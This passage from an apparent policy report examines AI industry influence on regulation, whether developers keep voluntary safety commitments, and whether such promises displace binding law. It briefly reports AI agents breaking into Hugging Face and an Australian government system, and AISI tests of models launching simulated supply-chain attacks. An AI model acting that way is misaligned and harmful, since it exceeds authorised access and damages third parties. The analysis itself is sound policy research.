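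- **Agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews).** Companies frame the problem before anyone drafts a rule, for example as a race with China, or publish their own safety policies as a model for regulators.
- **Advocacy (13).** Lobbyists and executives meet officials privately, at dinners and at briefings.
- **Academic capture (10).** Companies fund laboratories and conferences, and control the computing power that researchers need.
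- **Information management (9).** Companies withhold inconvenient facts and publicise favourable ones.
- **Status (7).** Officials defer to famous executives and to people who build the technology.
- **Media capture (7).** Companies shape the coverage that officials read.

A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds". The staffer compared arguing with them there to arguing with the military about military statistics, because the other side knows the numbers better and can always produce more.

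These counts measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how much policy it changed. The sample was small and excluded anyone then working for a developer. Most of the experts did not believe that the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

Later events support them on agenda-setting. The Seoul commitments built on safety policies that three of the signatories had already written, so those companies had settled much of the content before governments asked for commitments. This may well have been good policy, in which case it was influence without capture.

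Companies also have far more people lobbying on AI than anyone else. In Washington, the number of AI lobbyists more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Wei and colleagues cite these figures from campaign groups.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture. They searched for these patterns in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 cases. The most common cases involved either a story about regulation, such as the claim that it stifles innovation, or companies evading or stretching copyright, privacy and other laws. Others involved donations, officials who owned shares in the companies they regulated,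 and former policymakers who went to work for developers.

The catalogue is useful for knowing what to look for, but it doesn't establish that developers changed a decision in each of its 249 cases. A company that says a rule would stifle innovation is lobbying, but its claim is sometimes correct. News articles also over-represent conflict and are unlikely to report a quiet meeting that went well for a developer.

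Studies of comments, by contrast, can miss influence that came before the comment period. Comments open only when an agency publishes something, and by then officials have decided what the problem is and often drafted the solution. If a developer has already persuaded them, it will write a friendly letter, the final rule will match the draft, and a researcher will record no influence. These studies can also overstate influence. An agency that expects objections can put a harsh clause it never meant to keep in its draft and then remove it, so that companies appear to have won a concession.

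For frontier AI, there are often no public comments to study, because testing agreements, summit pledges and the talks that ended the ban on Fable 5 all took place without them. American agencies also increasingly skip public comment when they make ordinary rules. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first six months of Trump's second term, and found that officials had bypassed notice and comment for 182 of them.

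### Meeting registers

The simplest remedy is to publish who meets whom. OIRA, part of the White House budget office, reviews important rules before agencies issue them and logs its meetings with outsiders. These records let researchers study lobbying that never appears in public comments.

*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations that had gone through this review. Rules were more likely to change when groups had lobbied the office. Change was even more likely when only business groups had lobbied, but lobbying by public interest groups alone had no such effect. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* presents this as further evidence that the office exists to weaken rules. But the centre campaigns for stronger regulation, and the study cannot show whether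 the changes were bad. Groups may also choose to lobby on rules that were likely to change anyway.

The register let everyone see that the meetings had taken place, but it did not prevent influence, and business still did well. A list of names and dates also leaves out what people said, which matters most when a company is explaining technology that officials do not understand. Still, a similar register would be an improvement for most talks about frontier AI, because MPs would at least know which meetings to ask about.

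### Negotiated rulemaking

A more ambitious remedy is negotiated rulemaking, in which an American agency invites representatives of the affected groups to meet and agree on the text of a rule before the agency proposes it. Companies still bargain, but their opponents can hear them and object. Congress endorsed the method in 1990 and made it permanent in 1996. Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

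Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both promises against thirteen years of experience across all federal agencies. At the EPA, which had used the method most, opponents challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules in general. Government Executive's *Study* (1998) quotes his conclusion that negotiation had "not proven itself superior" to the ordinary procedure. In his view, it can even create new conflicts, such as over who gets a seat or what exactly the participants agreed.

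Twelve rules is a small sample, and agencies may have picked unusually contentious subjects for negotiation, so the comparison is imperfect. Other researchers objected that speed and lawsuits were the wrong measures. Kerwin and Langbein (1995) had studied eight EPA negotiations on subjects such as pollution from wood stoves, seven of which ended in agreement. Freeman and Langbein drew on that research and found that negotiation was better than the ordinary procedure at producing information, helping participants learn and building trust. They also found that it made rules more legitimate, meaning more acceptable to the people who had helped to write them.

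Better information would be very valuable to an AI regulator, and might justify some extra lawsuits. Legitimacy in this sense is a weaker argument for the process. If the worry is that companies have too much say, their satisfaction with the result is no reassurance, because a captured process would satisfy them too. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* reports that researchers disagree about both the effects and how to measure them.

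The EU's code of practice was close to a negotiated rule, although its chairs did not need anyone's agreement to the text. But one of the main advantages of negotiating in the same room is that participants can answer each other on the spot, and copyright holders and rights groups could not do this with developers, who had their own workshops.

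## Do companies keep the commitments they make?

The largest developers have kept many of their promises to governments, especially those that were easy to keep or that customers wanted anyway. They have done worse on demanding promises, and several have weakened the most demanding one, to stop work on a model if they could not make it safe. But most of the evidence comes from what companies publish about themselves, so it shows what they disclose better than what they do.

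### How to score a vague promise

The companies that signed the 2023 White House list committed to "protecting children", among many other things. Judging whether a company has done that requires first deciding what would count. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set criteria for all eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the text into 30 items, each taken from the wording of the White House document, and gave a company one point for each item it had published enough evidence of doing. To earn the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

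Researchers scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, using only what the companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every yes-or-no item and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. This level of disagreement shows how much the White House wording left open to interpretation.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, got 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. This is plausible, since White House officials had worked out the list with that group. A high score may therefore partly reflect how little a company had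 to change.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results section, because Palantir gets zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws and 35% on red-teaming, though OpenAI and Anthropic got full marks for both. Only those two could show that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies had published what their models can do, which a company has to do anyway to sell its models.

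This method is unfair to a company that acts on its commitments but does not publish what it has done. Only one of the eight commitments required publication, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. A company could therefore score zero for security because it sensibly kept its defences secret. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three security points, so other companies could probably have disclosed more.

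The scoring was generous in other ways. Watermarking averaged 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The share of promises that companies have actually kept could be higher or lower than 53%.

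Companies could remove much of this doubt with little effort. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require a public report, for example after six months.

### Later scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard.

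Stelling and colleagues graded what the frameworks promise but did not check whether companies follow them. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise worded so vaguely.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five answered, so that it could give credit for some things they had not published. But the institute could not check individual claims and had to assume that official reports were true.

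Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers add their own safety controls. The grades therefore partly reflect the graders' views on how much safety is enough.

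| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Content of safety frameworks | Safety practice, policy and disclosure |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Items | 30 | 65 | 37 |
| Best | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | Average 53% | Median 18% | D- |
| Worst | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

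Anthropic's scores of 80% on the first scale and 34% on the second are compatible. The promises companies made to governments were modest, so a company can keep most of them and still fall far short of what an aviation regulator would expect.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The main Seoul commitment is easier to check, because companies promised to publish a safety framework by a set date, the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks from 20 signatories in March 2025. Ten came from the original 16 companies and two from later signatories, Magic and Nvidia. The six original companies without one were IBM, Inflection, Samsung, Zhipu, Paris-based Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

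Publishing a document did not always fulfill the commitment. xAI's was only a draft, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded the week after the summit that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment.

The companies that missed the deadline have been slow to publish frameworks since. Stelling and colleagues still counted twelve in December 2025, and in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found none from Mistral or from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Mistral has signed the EU code, which requires it to give a framework to the AI Office, so it may have an unpublished one, but that would not meet the commitment it made at Seoul to publish one.

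### Rewriting the promise

A company can change the commitments in its published framework, as Anthropic did on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but the new version does not. The new version also recommends that the whole industry protect model weights from theft by foreign states, which the old policy had set as a future requirement for Anthropic.

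Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any commitment that works this way has the same flaw if the company that would face these consequences also takes the measurement.

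Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added some new duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models if it thinks they pose significant extra risks. An outside reviewer checks each year whether it has followed its main procedures. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because a footnote in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had not matched them. They prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company would not follow. But many people had believed the pledge, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

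Williams and Freund worried that other companies would loosen their promises without adding new reporting. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pause pledges, though it did not establish that they were copying Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify, a condition that makes the promise almost impossible to break.

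These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, summarised by the law firm Freshfields, not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's own thresholds. But because each company sets those thresholds, it can avoid breaking the promise by rewriting its policy before a model exceeds them.

Some revisions have made frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and Meta has committed to publishing a specification of how its models should behave. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders need a log of changes, with reasons, to tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat from a commitment. Outsiders also need to read the log often, since Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy by 8 July.

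### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use, without publishing a safety report. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, has compiled a timeline of what followed. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card, the document in which it reports safety tests, because the release was "experimental". The card was still missing on 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported that critics considered this a breach of Google's promises to the White House and at Seoul. Google published the card later.

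That August, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They called the model card Google eventually published "minimal" and complained that it gave no real detail about outside testing, according to Fortune (2025). They also objected that Google had refused to confirm whether AISI had tested the model. Lord Browne warned in an accompanying statement of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

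A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google acknowledged that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it.

The complaint about the missing report is persuasive. The White House commitments covered public reporting on models more powerful than any already released, and Google advertised this model as the leader on common benchmarks. Calling the release experimental did not reduce the risk, since anyone could use the model. Google's best defence is that neither the White House list nor the Seoul text gave a deadline for reporting on a particular model.

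Whether the complaint about AISI is justified depends on which commitment is applied. The Seoul text required companies to assess risks before release but let them decide whether to involve outsiders. At Bletchley, developers had agreed to give the institute access before release, so testing a model only afterwards does not meet that commitment. No official body was responsible for settling the dispute.

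### Did companies report the 2026 incidents promptly?

OpenAI took about three months to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. The EU code gives its signatories two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on severity. New York's law allows 72 hours for a critical safety incident, and California's allows 15 days.

OpenAI reported the German wiki case to the EU. The Commission held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, but those talks do not establish when it first heard about the attack on Hugging Face or Anthropic's break-ins.

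OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It had already signed the EU code and was subject to California's law, so it may have meant that it had no policy beyond those duties. Anthropic has a written procedure, under which staff decide whether an event is serious, an incident commander assembles a team, and the company reports to authorities within the legal deadlines.

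But those deadlines would probably not have helped Australia, even if its government had been entitled to the reports. California and New York count only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- a breach of model weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

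An agent that enters a statistics portal without hurting anyone is unlikely to meet any of these definitions. A company could therefore obey both laws without telling a government that the company's agent had entered its system.

Companies have also promised to warn one another. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum reported that they had done so successfully, but did not disclose which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident were involved.

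### Responsible Care, a promise with measured results

None of this research can show whether a promise made anyone safer. To show that, researchers would have to measure harm and compare the companies with others that had promised nothing. Researchers were able to do both when they studied Responsible Care, a scheme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. A few years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole industry had fallen.

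All members of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required them to reduce waste but didn't specify by how much, and each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the scheme's results. Federal law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners had joined the scheme. King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

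Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members after joining, but the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox also acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more carefully. Their results are therefore better evidence that the scheme did not help than that it did harm.

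Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, finding that membership in the scheme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join.

Yet toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry during the years King and Lenox studied, so many Responsible Care members could truthfully have reported progress. A score without a comparison group, like the one for the White House commitments, might have made the program look like a success.

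The industry replied that it had changed the scheme. The Duke Chronicle (2002) reported that the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King and Lenox had suggested that informed outsiders might be needed to check members and impose sanctions. Outside certification of the whole scheme became compulsory in 2005, but it made no measurable difference to members' average emissions through 2010. The six companies that have promised Trump to hire auditors could face the same problem, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures without showing that the procedures work.

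King and Lenox contrasted the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where the scholar Joseph Rees had judged self-regulation highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had few companies and little competition, and a government regulator could order a plant to shut down. Frontier AI also has few companies, but competition among them is the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause pledge.

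Harm from AI is also much harder to measure than pollution. Developers file no public record of harm like the chemical industry's emissions reports. Most of the leading American developers have made similar promises, so there are few companies without them to use as a comparison. The worst harms may be rare and sudden, so several years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the safeguards work. The nearest substitute for emissions data would be results from government testers who repeat the same tests on each new model, as AISI did when it compared how often three OpenAI models launched simulated supply-chain attacks. Researchers could then see whether models behave better after a company makes a promise, but only for companies that keep giving AISI their models.

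## Does voluntary engagement replace binding rules?

According to the substitution argument, a company's voluntary promise can leave the public worse off, even if the company keeps it, if it persuades a government to drop a law that would have achieved more. Research on environmental policy supports parts of this argument, but the evidence on AI is thinner. Britain, Canada and Australia relied on voluntary measures and have no frontier AI law in force, but their governments mostly seem to have had reasons other than company promises for not legislating.

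### How a promise could displace a law

Passing a law usually requires people to campaign for it, which is expensive. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models an industry that restrains itself just enough that consumers no longer think it worth the trouble to organise and demand a law. The paper also examines releases of toxic chemicals, using the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and finds that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. Companies therefore seem to restrain themselves more when they fear a law, but this doesn't show that their restraint prevented one.

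Consumers in this model give up the campaign without being deceived. They get the industry's restraint without having to fight for it, and it leaves them at least as well off as an expensive fight for something better. But they need to know what the restraint is worth, and outsiders have had trouble establishing even whether AI companies have kept their promises.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary action by companies weakens the demand for a law. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The result for activists is the most surprising, since they should be the hardest to satisfy.

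The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. If AI works the same way, the Seoul commitments, which most of the leading American developers signed, should reduce the demand for a law more than one company's safety policy does. The Paris Call should reduce it less, because Google and Meta stayed out. But supporting regulation in an experiment is different from voting on a real bill. A promise about AI could also increase the demand for a law by alerting people to a danger they had never considered.

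Promises also take up officials' time and money. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) compared the £400 million the British government had allocated to AISI until the end of the decade with the £10 million it had given existing regulators to build their AI skills. The testers at AISI were getting forty times as much as the regulators, although only the regulators can enforce anything. AISI's expertise would be just as useful under a law, so the money is not necessarily wasted. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models regulation, self-regulation and consumer boycotts together, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Delay is a particular problem in AI, where companies replace their models within months.

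Companies' voluntary promises may settle much of what a later law requires. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety evaluations to steer governments towards voluntary standards. A company tests what its model can do and promises particular safeguards if the model reaches a certain level of capability. They say companies call the tests rigorous when defending these policies, but call the science of testing too young when a legislator wants to impose requirements. Further research, some of it funded by the companies, then makes the voluntary policies look more rigorous. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn the ground ahead of a wildfire to stop it spreading.

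Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI bill, in 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had also called risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023, when it urged the US government to help improve such evaluation. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts the federal testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the tech industry's fierce opposition to SB 1047. The contrast fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which had concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

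The science of evaluation was immature in 2024, as the companies argued, although the argument also suited them. Yew and Judge accept that evaluations may be useful, and they do not measure whether the companies' argument changed any legislator's vote. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's next bill, in 2025, so its appeal to immature science did not commit it to opposing every law. But SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and follow the kind of safety policies that some of them had invented, which is what one would expect if voluntary promises set the terms of later rules.

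In Britain, cooperation may displace a law in another way. AISI has valuable early access to models, which ministers risk losing if legislation offends the developers. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has made this his main argument against compulsory testing. The argument is stronger when companies keep their promises, because ministers would have little reason to protect an arrangement that brought no benefit.

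### A worked example

Suppose a law would cost an AI firm 100 and benefit the public 200, and has a 50% chance of passing. The firm can cut that chance to 20% by making a promise that costs it 20 and applies only if the law doesn't pass. The table shows the average outcome for the firm and the public, weighted by probability.

| | No promise | Promise worth 40 to the public | Promise worth 80 to the public |
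|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Firm's expected cost | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36 |
| Public's expected benefit | 0.5 × 200 = 100 | 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 40 = 72 | 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 80 = 104 |

The firm saves 14 whether its promise is worth 40 or 80 to the public. The public loses 28 in the first case and gains 4 in the second. It breaks even when the promise is worth 75, so the promise has to deliver more than a third of the law's benefit to make up for the law's lower chance of passing.

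The public loses from a promise that gives it twice what the firm spends because the law also gives it twice what the firm spends, so the public loses two units for every unit the firm saves. Both sides can gain only if the promise protects people more cheaply than the law would. This is quite possible, since a developer may know cheaper ways to reduce a risk than legislators do.

The firm also has to keep its promise. If it does half of what it promised, and the benefit also halves, a promise worth 80 delivers only 40 and the public loses. When researchers scored companies on the White House commitments, the average was 53%, although the scores measured what companies disclosed more than what they did.

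The firm would make this promise only if it expected the promise to make the law less likely. If the chance of a law stayed at 50%, the promise would raise the firm's expected cost from 50 to 60. The promise saves the firm money only if it brings the chance below 37.5%. If the chance started at only 10%, the firm's expected cost would be 10, so it would not spend 20 even to remove the threat completely.

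A government that is unlikely to legislate should therefore get few burdensome promises from companies, unless the companies want something else from it. This may explain why six companies promised President Trump in 2026 that they would hire auditors, although Congress was not close to passing a frontier AI law. They had other reasons to please the administration, which had shown in June that it could force a company to withdraw its models.

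The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The hardest to estimate is how likely a law would have been without the company's promise, because once the company has made it, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

### The case for talking first

Supporters of voluntary engagement answer that a government has to learn what to require before it can write a good law. The Tony Blair Institute made this case in September 2024, in a position paper it prepared with people from industry, universities and civil society. It supported turning companies' promises into legal duties but advised ministers not to rush, because experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing and how to test for them, and because some voluntary commitments would be hard to translate into law. The Institute therefore recommended a short list of duties for well-resourced developers,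 with specialists filling in the technical details later. It also wanted AISI to remain a scientific body, because companies might trust AISI less if it became a regulator.

Since then, AISI has learned how often some models attack outside systems in simulations, and how much less often they do so when given clearer instructions. A law passed in 2023 could hardly have required such a test, because few people were then thinking about AI agents that plant malicious code in other people's software.

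Voluntary practice can also make a later law easier to pass and comply with. By the time California passed SB 53, the leading developers already had safety frameworks and staff to maintain them, so they had less to build and less reason to oppose the bill. *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite's summary of his theory on his website, describes industry leaders raising the standard of self-regulation and then dragging laggards up to it. This happened to some extent after Seoul, when companies that had never published a framework had to write one. But a law that copies existing practice is easier to pass and comply with partly because it requires little more.

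The best argument for waiting is that an early rule can cover the wrong models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points to rules that apply only to models above some threshold, usually the amount of computing power used in training. Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both contain such rules. Developers then learned to build "reasoning" models by giving existing language models much more training. According to Ball, many thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly among the most capable. A fixed threshold also becomes too broad with time, because today's frontier models will soon be ordinary and small firms will be able to build them.

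Ball still supports some government regulation, but he would rather regulate the company than the model, since a company changes less quickly. SB 53 partly takes this approach by applying its strictest rules only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Ball proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. This voluntary scheme would still need a statute, because companies cannot grant themselves immunity.

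A poorly targeted law can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe, plausibly because the creator does less safety work when it knows the specialist must do some. Suitable standards for both firms, however, improve safety and performance compared with no regulation. This is an argument for putting duties on the developer, which voluntary commitments also try to do but cannot enforce.

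The need to learn first is a persuasive reason to delay the details of a law, but a less persuasive reason to delay the law itself, because legislators can set a broad duty and leave the tests to experts, as the EU did. The argument also depends on the level of risk, which changes. The Tony Blair Institute wrote in 2024 that frontier models posed limited cyber, biological and national security risks that did not justify restrictive regulation. Since then, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government system.

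Learning about AI models does not necessarily lead governments to pass laws. Few governments know as much about unreleased models as Britain's, yet Australia has more ambitious plans to legislate, though its clearest lesson came from a break-in that OpenAI reported three months late. Britain has a narrower amendment before Parliament, and its business secretary opposes going further. Ministers followed the institute's advice not to rush. The institute also wanted a clear timetable for further legislation, but ministers missed the one-year deadline they had set themselves.

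### Why cooperation needs a threat

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, reject the choice between trusting companies and punishing them. They think a regulator should begin with persuasion, respond to defiance with gradually tougher measures, and forgive a company that starts to cooperate. They draw this as a pyramid, because the regulator should use each tougher measure less often than the one below it. In their example for a single company, the steps are:

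1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. temporary suspension of a licence, or closure of a plant
6. permanent loss of the licence

A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. It starts with self-regulation. If that fails, the state requires companies to write their own rules, approves those rules, and enforces them when the companies do not. At the next two levels, the government writes the rules itself, first with discretion about punishment and then with mandatory punishment. An industry that knows the state is willing to escalate has a reason to make self-regulation work and to discipline members who might provoke stricter rules.

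Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators with severe powers will rarely need to use them. They cite a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies that identified a group of "benign big guns", which could take over banks or shut down broadcasters but almost never did. The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others. A regulator captured by its industry would also leave its powers unused, so their lack of use alone does not show that the threat worked. Ayres and Braithwaite recognise that cooperation can lead to capture, and propose giving citizens' groups a role in the process to counter it.

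One drastic power is a poor substitute for several moderate ones. A regulator that can only take a television station off the air will hardly ever do it, and the station knows this. Companies can then delay, because bargaining over compliance is cheaper than complying. Small penalties that increase with each refusal discourage delay.

Britain has only the bottom level of this pyramid for frontier AI, although the inspection power that ministers proposed in October would add another. The EU has most of the levels, from requests for information to formal investigations and fines.

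When the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, it went almost straight from the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid to the top. It did so even though their theory predicts that regulators will shrink from such a drastic step, and Anthropic soon agreed to cooperate more. A threat can therefore be credible without gradual escalation. But Ayres and Braithwaite would have wanted the government to give plenty of warning and time to comply, because companies that think a regulator is unjust may resist it or hide problems from it.

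SB 53 resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme in which companies write rules that the state enforces, except that California does not approve the rules first. A company can therefore write a vague framework and comply with it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small, at less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer the strictest rules cover. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that if the maximum penalty is too low, a bold company may find it profitable to break the rules.

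### Five governments compared

If a credible threat makes cooperation work, binding rules should be more common where governments maintained such a threat. The table compares five governments as of December 2026. A fallback power is the power to impose rules if the voluntary process fails.

| | Deadline | Fallback power | Credible threat of a law | Did a binding rule follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
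| UK | A promise in 2024 to legislate within a year, which ministers missed | None | Weak, as ministers kept postponing the bill | No; an inspection power is before Parliament |
| EU | 2 May 2025 for the code, and 2 August 2025 for the duties | The Commission could write common rules itself | Strong, as the AI Act had already passed | The rule came before the code |
| California | None | None | Strong, as legislators had already passed SB 1047 | Yes, SB 53 in 2025 |
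| Canada | None | None | Moderate at first, as a bill was before Parliament | No; the bill died in January 2025 |
| Australia | None | None | Moderate in 2024, weak in 2025, stronger since September 2026 | Not yet; ministers have announced a regulator |

The EU and California both have binding rules, and in both places legislators had already passed a bill before the experts started work. Newsom vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, but the vote had shown developers that the legislature was willing to act. In Canada and Australia, the threat of binding rules depended instead on ministers, who could be replaced or change their minds. A deadline and a fallback power probably helped the EU finish its code, but they cannot be necessary for a law, since California passed one without either.

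The EU is a poor test of the substitution argument because companies were negotiating the details of a law that already bound them, and could at most weaken it. California is a better test because most leading developers had published voluntary frameworks before SB 53. Legislators still passed the bill, so voluntary promises do not always prevent a law. The promises may have led to a weaker one, since legislators left out independent audits and a general duty to prevent harm.

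Five cases are far too few to establish causation. The EU had a legal deadline, a fallback power and a strong threat, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. It is also easy to call a threat credible because a law followed, which makes the pattern partly circular. The passage of SB 1047 is better evidence because it was visible before the outcome. But Canada's bill was visible too, and in 2023 an observer could reasonably have expected it to pass.

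The cases are also not independent. The same few companies negotiated in all five places, and they used agreements in one to argue about another, as OpenAI did when it asked California to accept a signature on the EU code as compliance. A law in California may also reduce the pressure for one elsewhere, since people everywhere can use its disclosures. The table includes no similar democracy that avoided voluntary engagement altogether, so it can't show what would have happened without such engagement. The British and Australian outcomes could change within a year.

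### Other reasons why laws stalled

Governments may choose voluntary agreements because they are already unable to pass a law. Lyon (2000) modelled this possibility for environmental policy in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. In his model, public voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a pollution tax impossible. In that case, the agreement results from the failure to regulate, so it cannot be blamed for that failure.

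The White House commitments of July 2023 fit this account fairly well. President Biden could not make Congress pass a law, so he accepted what the companies would offer. Three months later he made some reporting compulsory, which suggests that the promises had not satisfied him. His successor ended that requirement after the 2024 election.

Elections and resignations also explain much of what happened elsewhere. Canada's bill failed because Justin Trudeau resigned, and there is no sign that the voluntary code, which most of the largest developers never signed, had made the bill seem unnecessary. Australia dropped its proposed guardrails after the minister who had put them forward lost his post.

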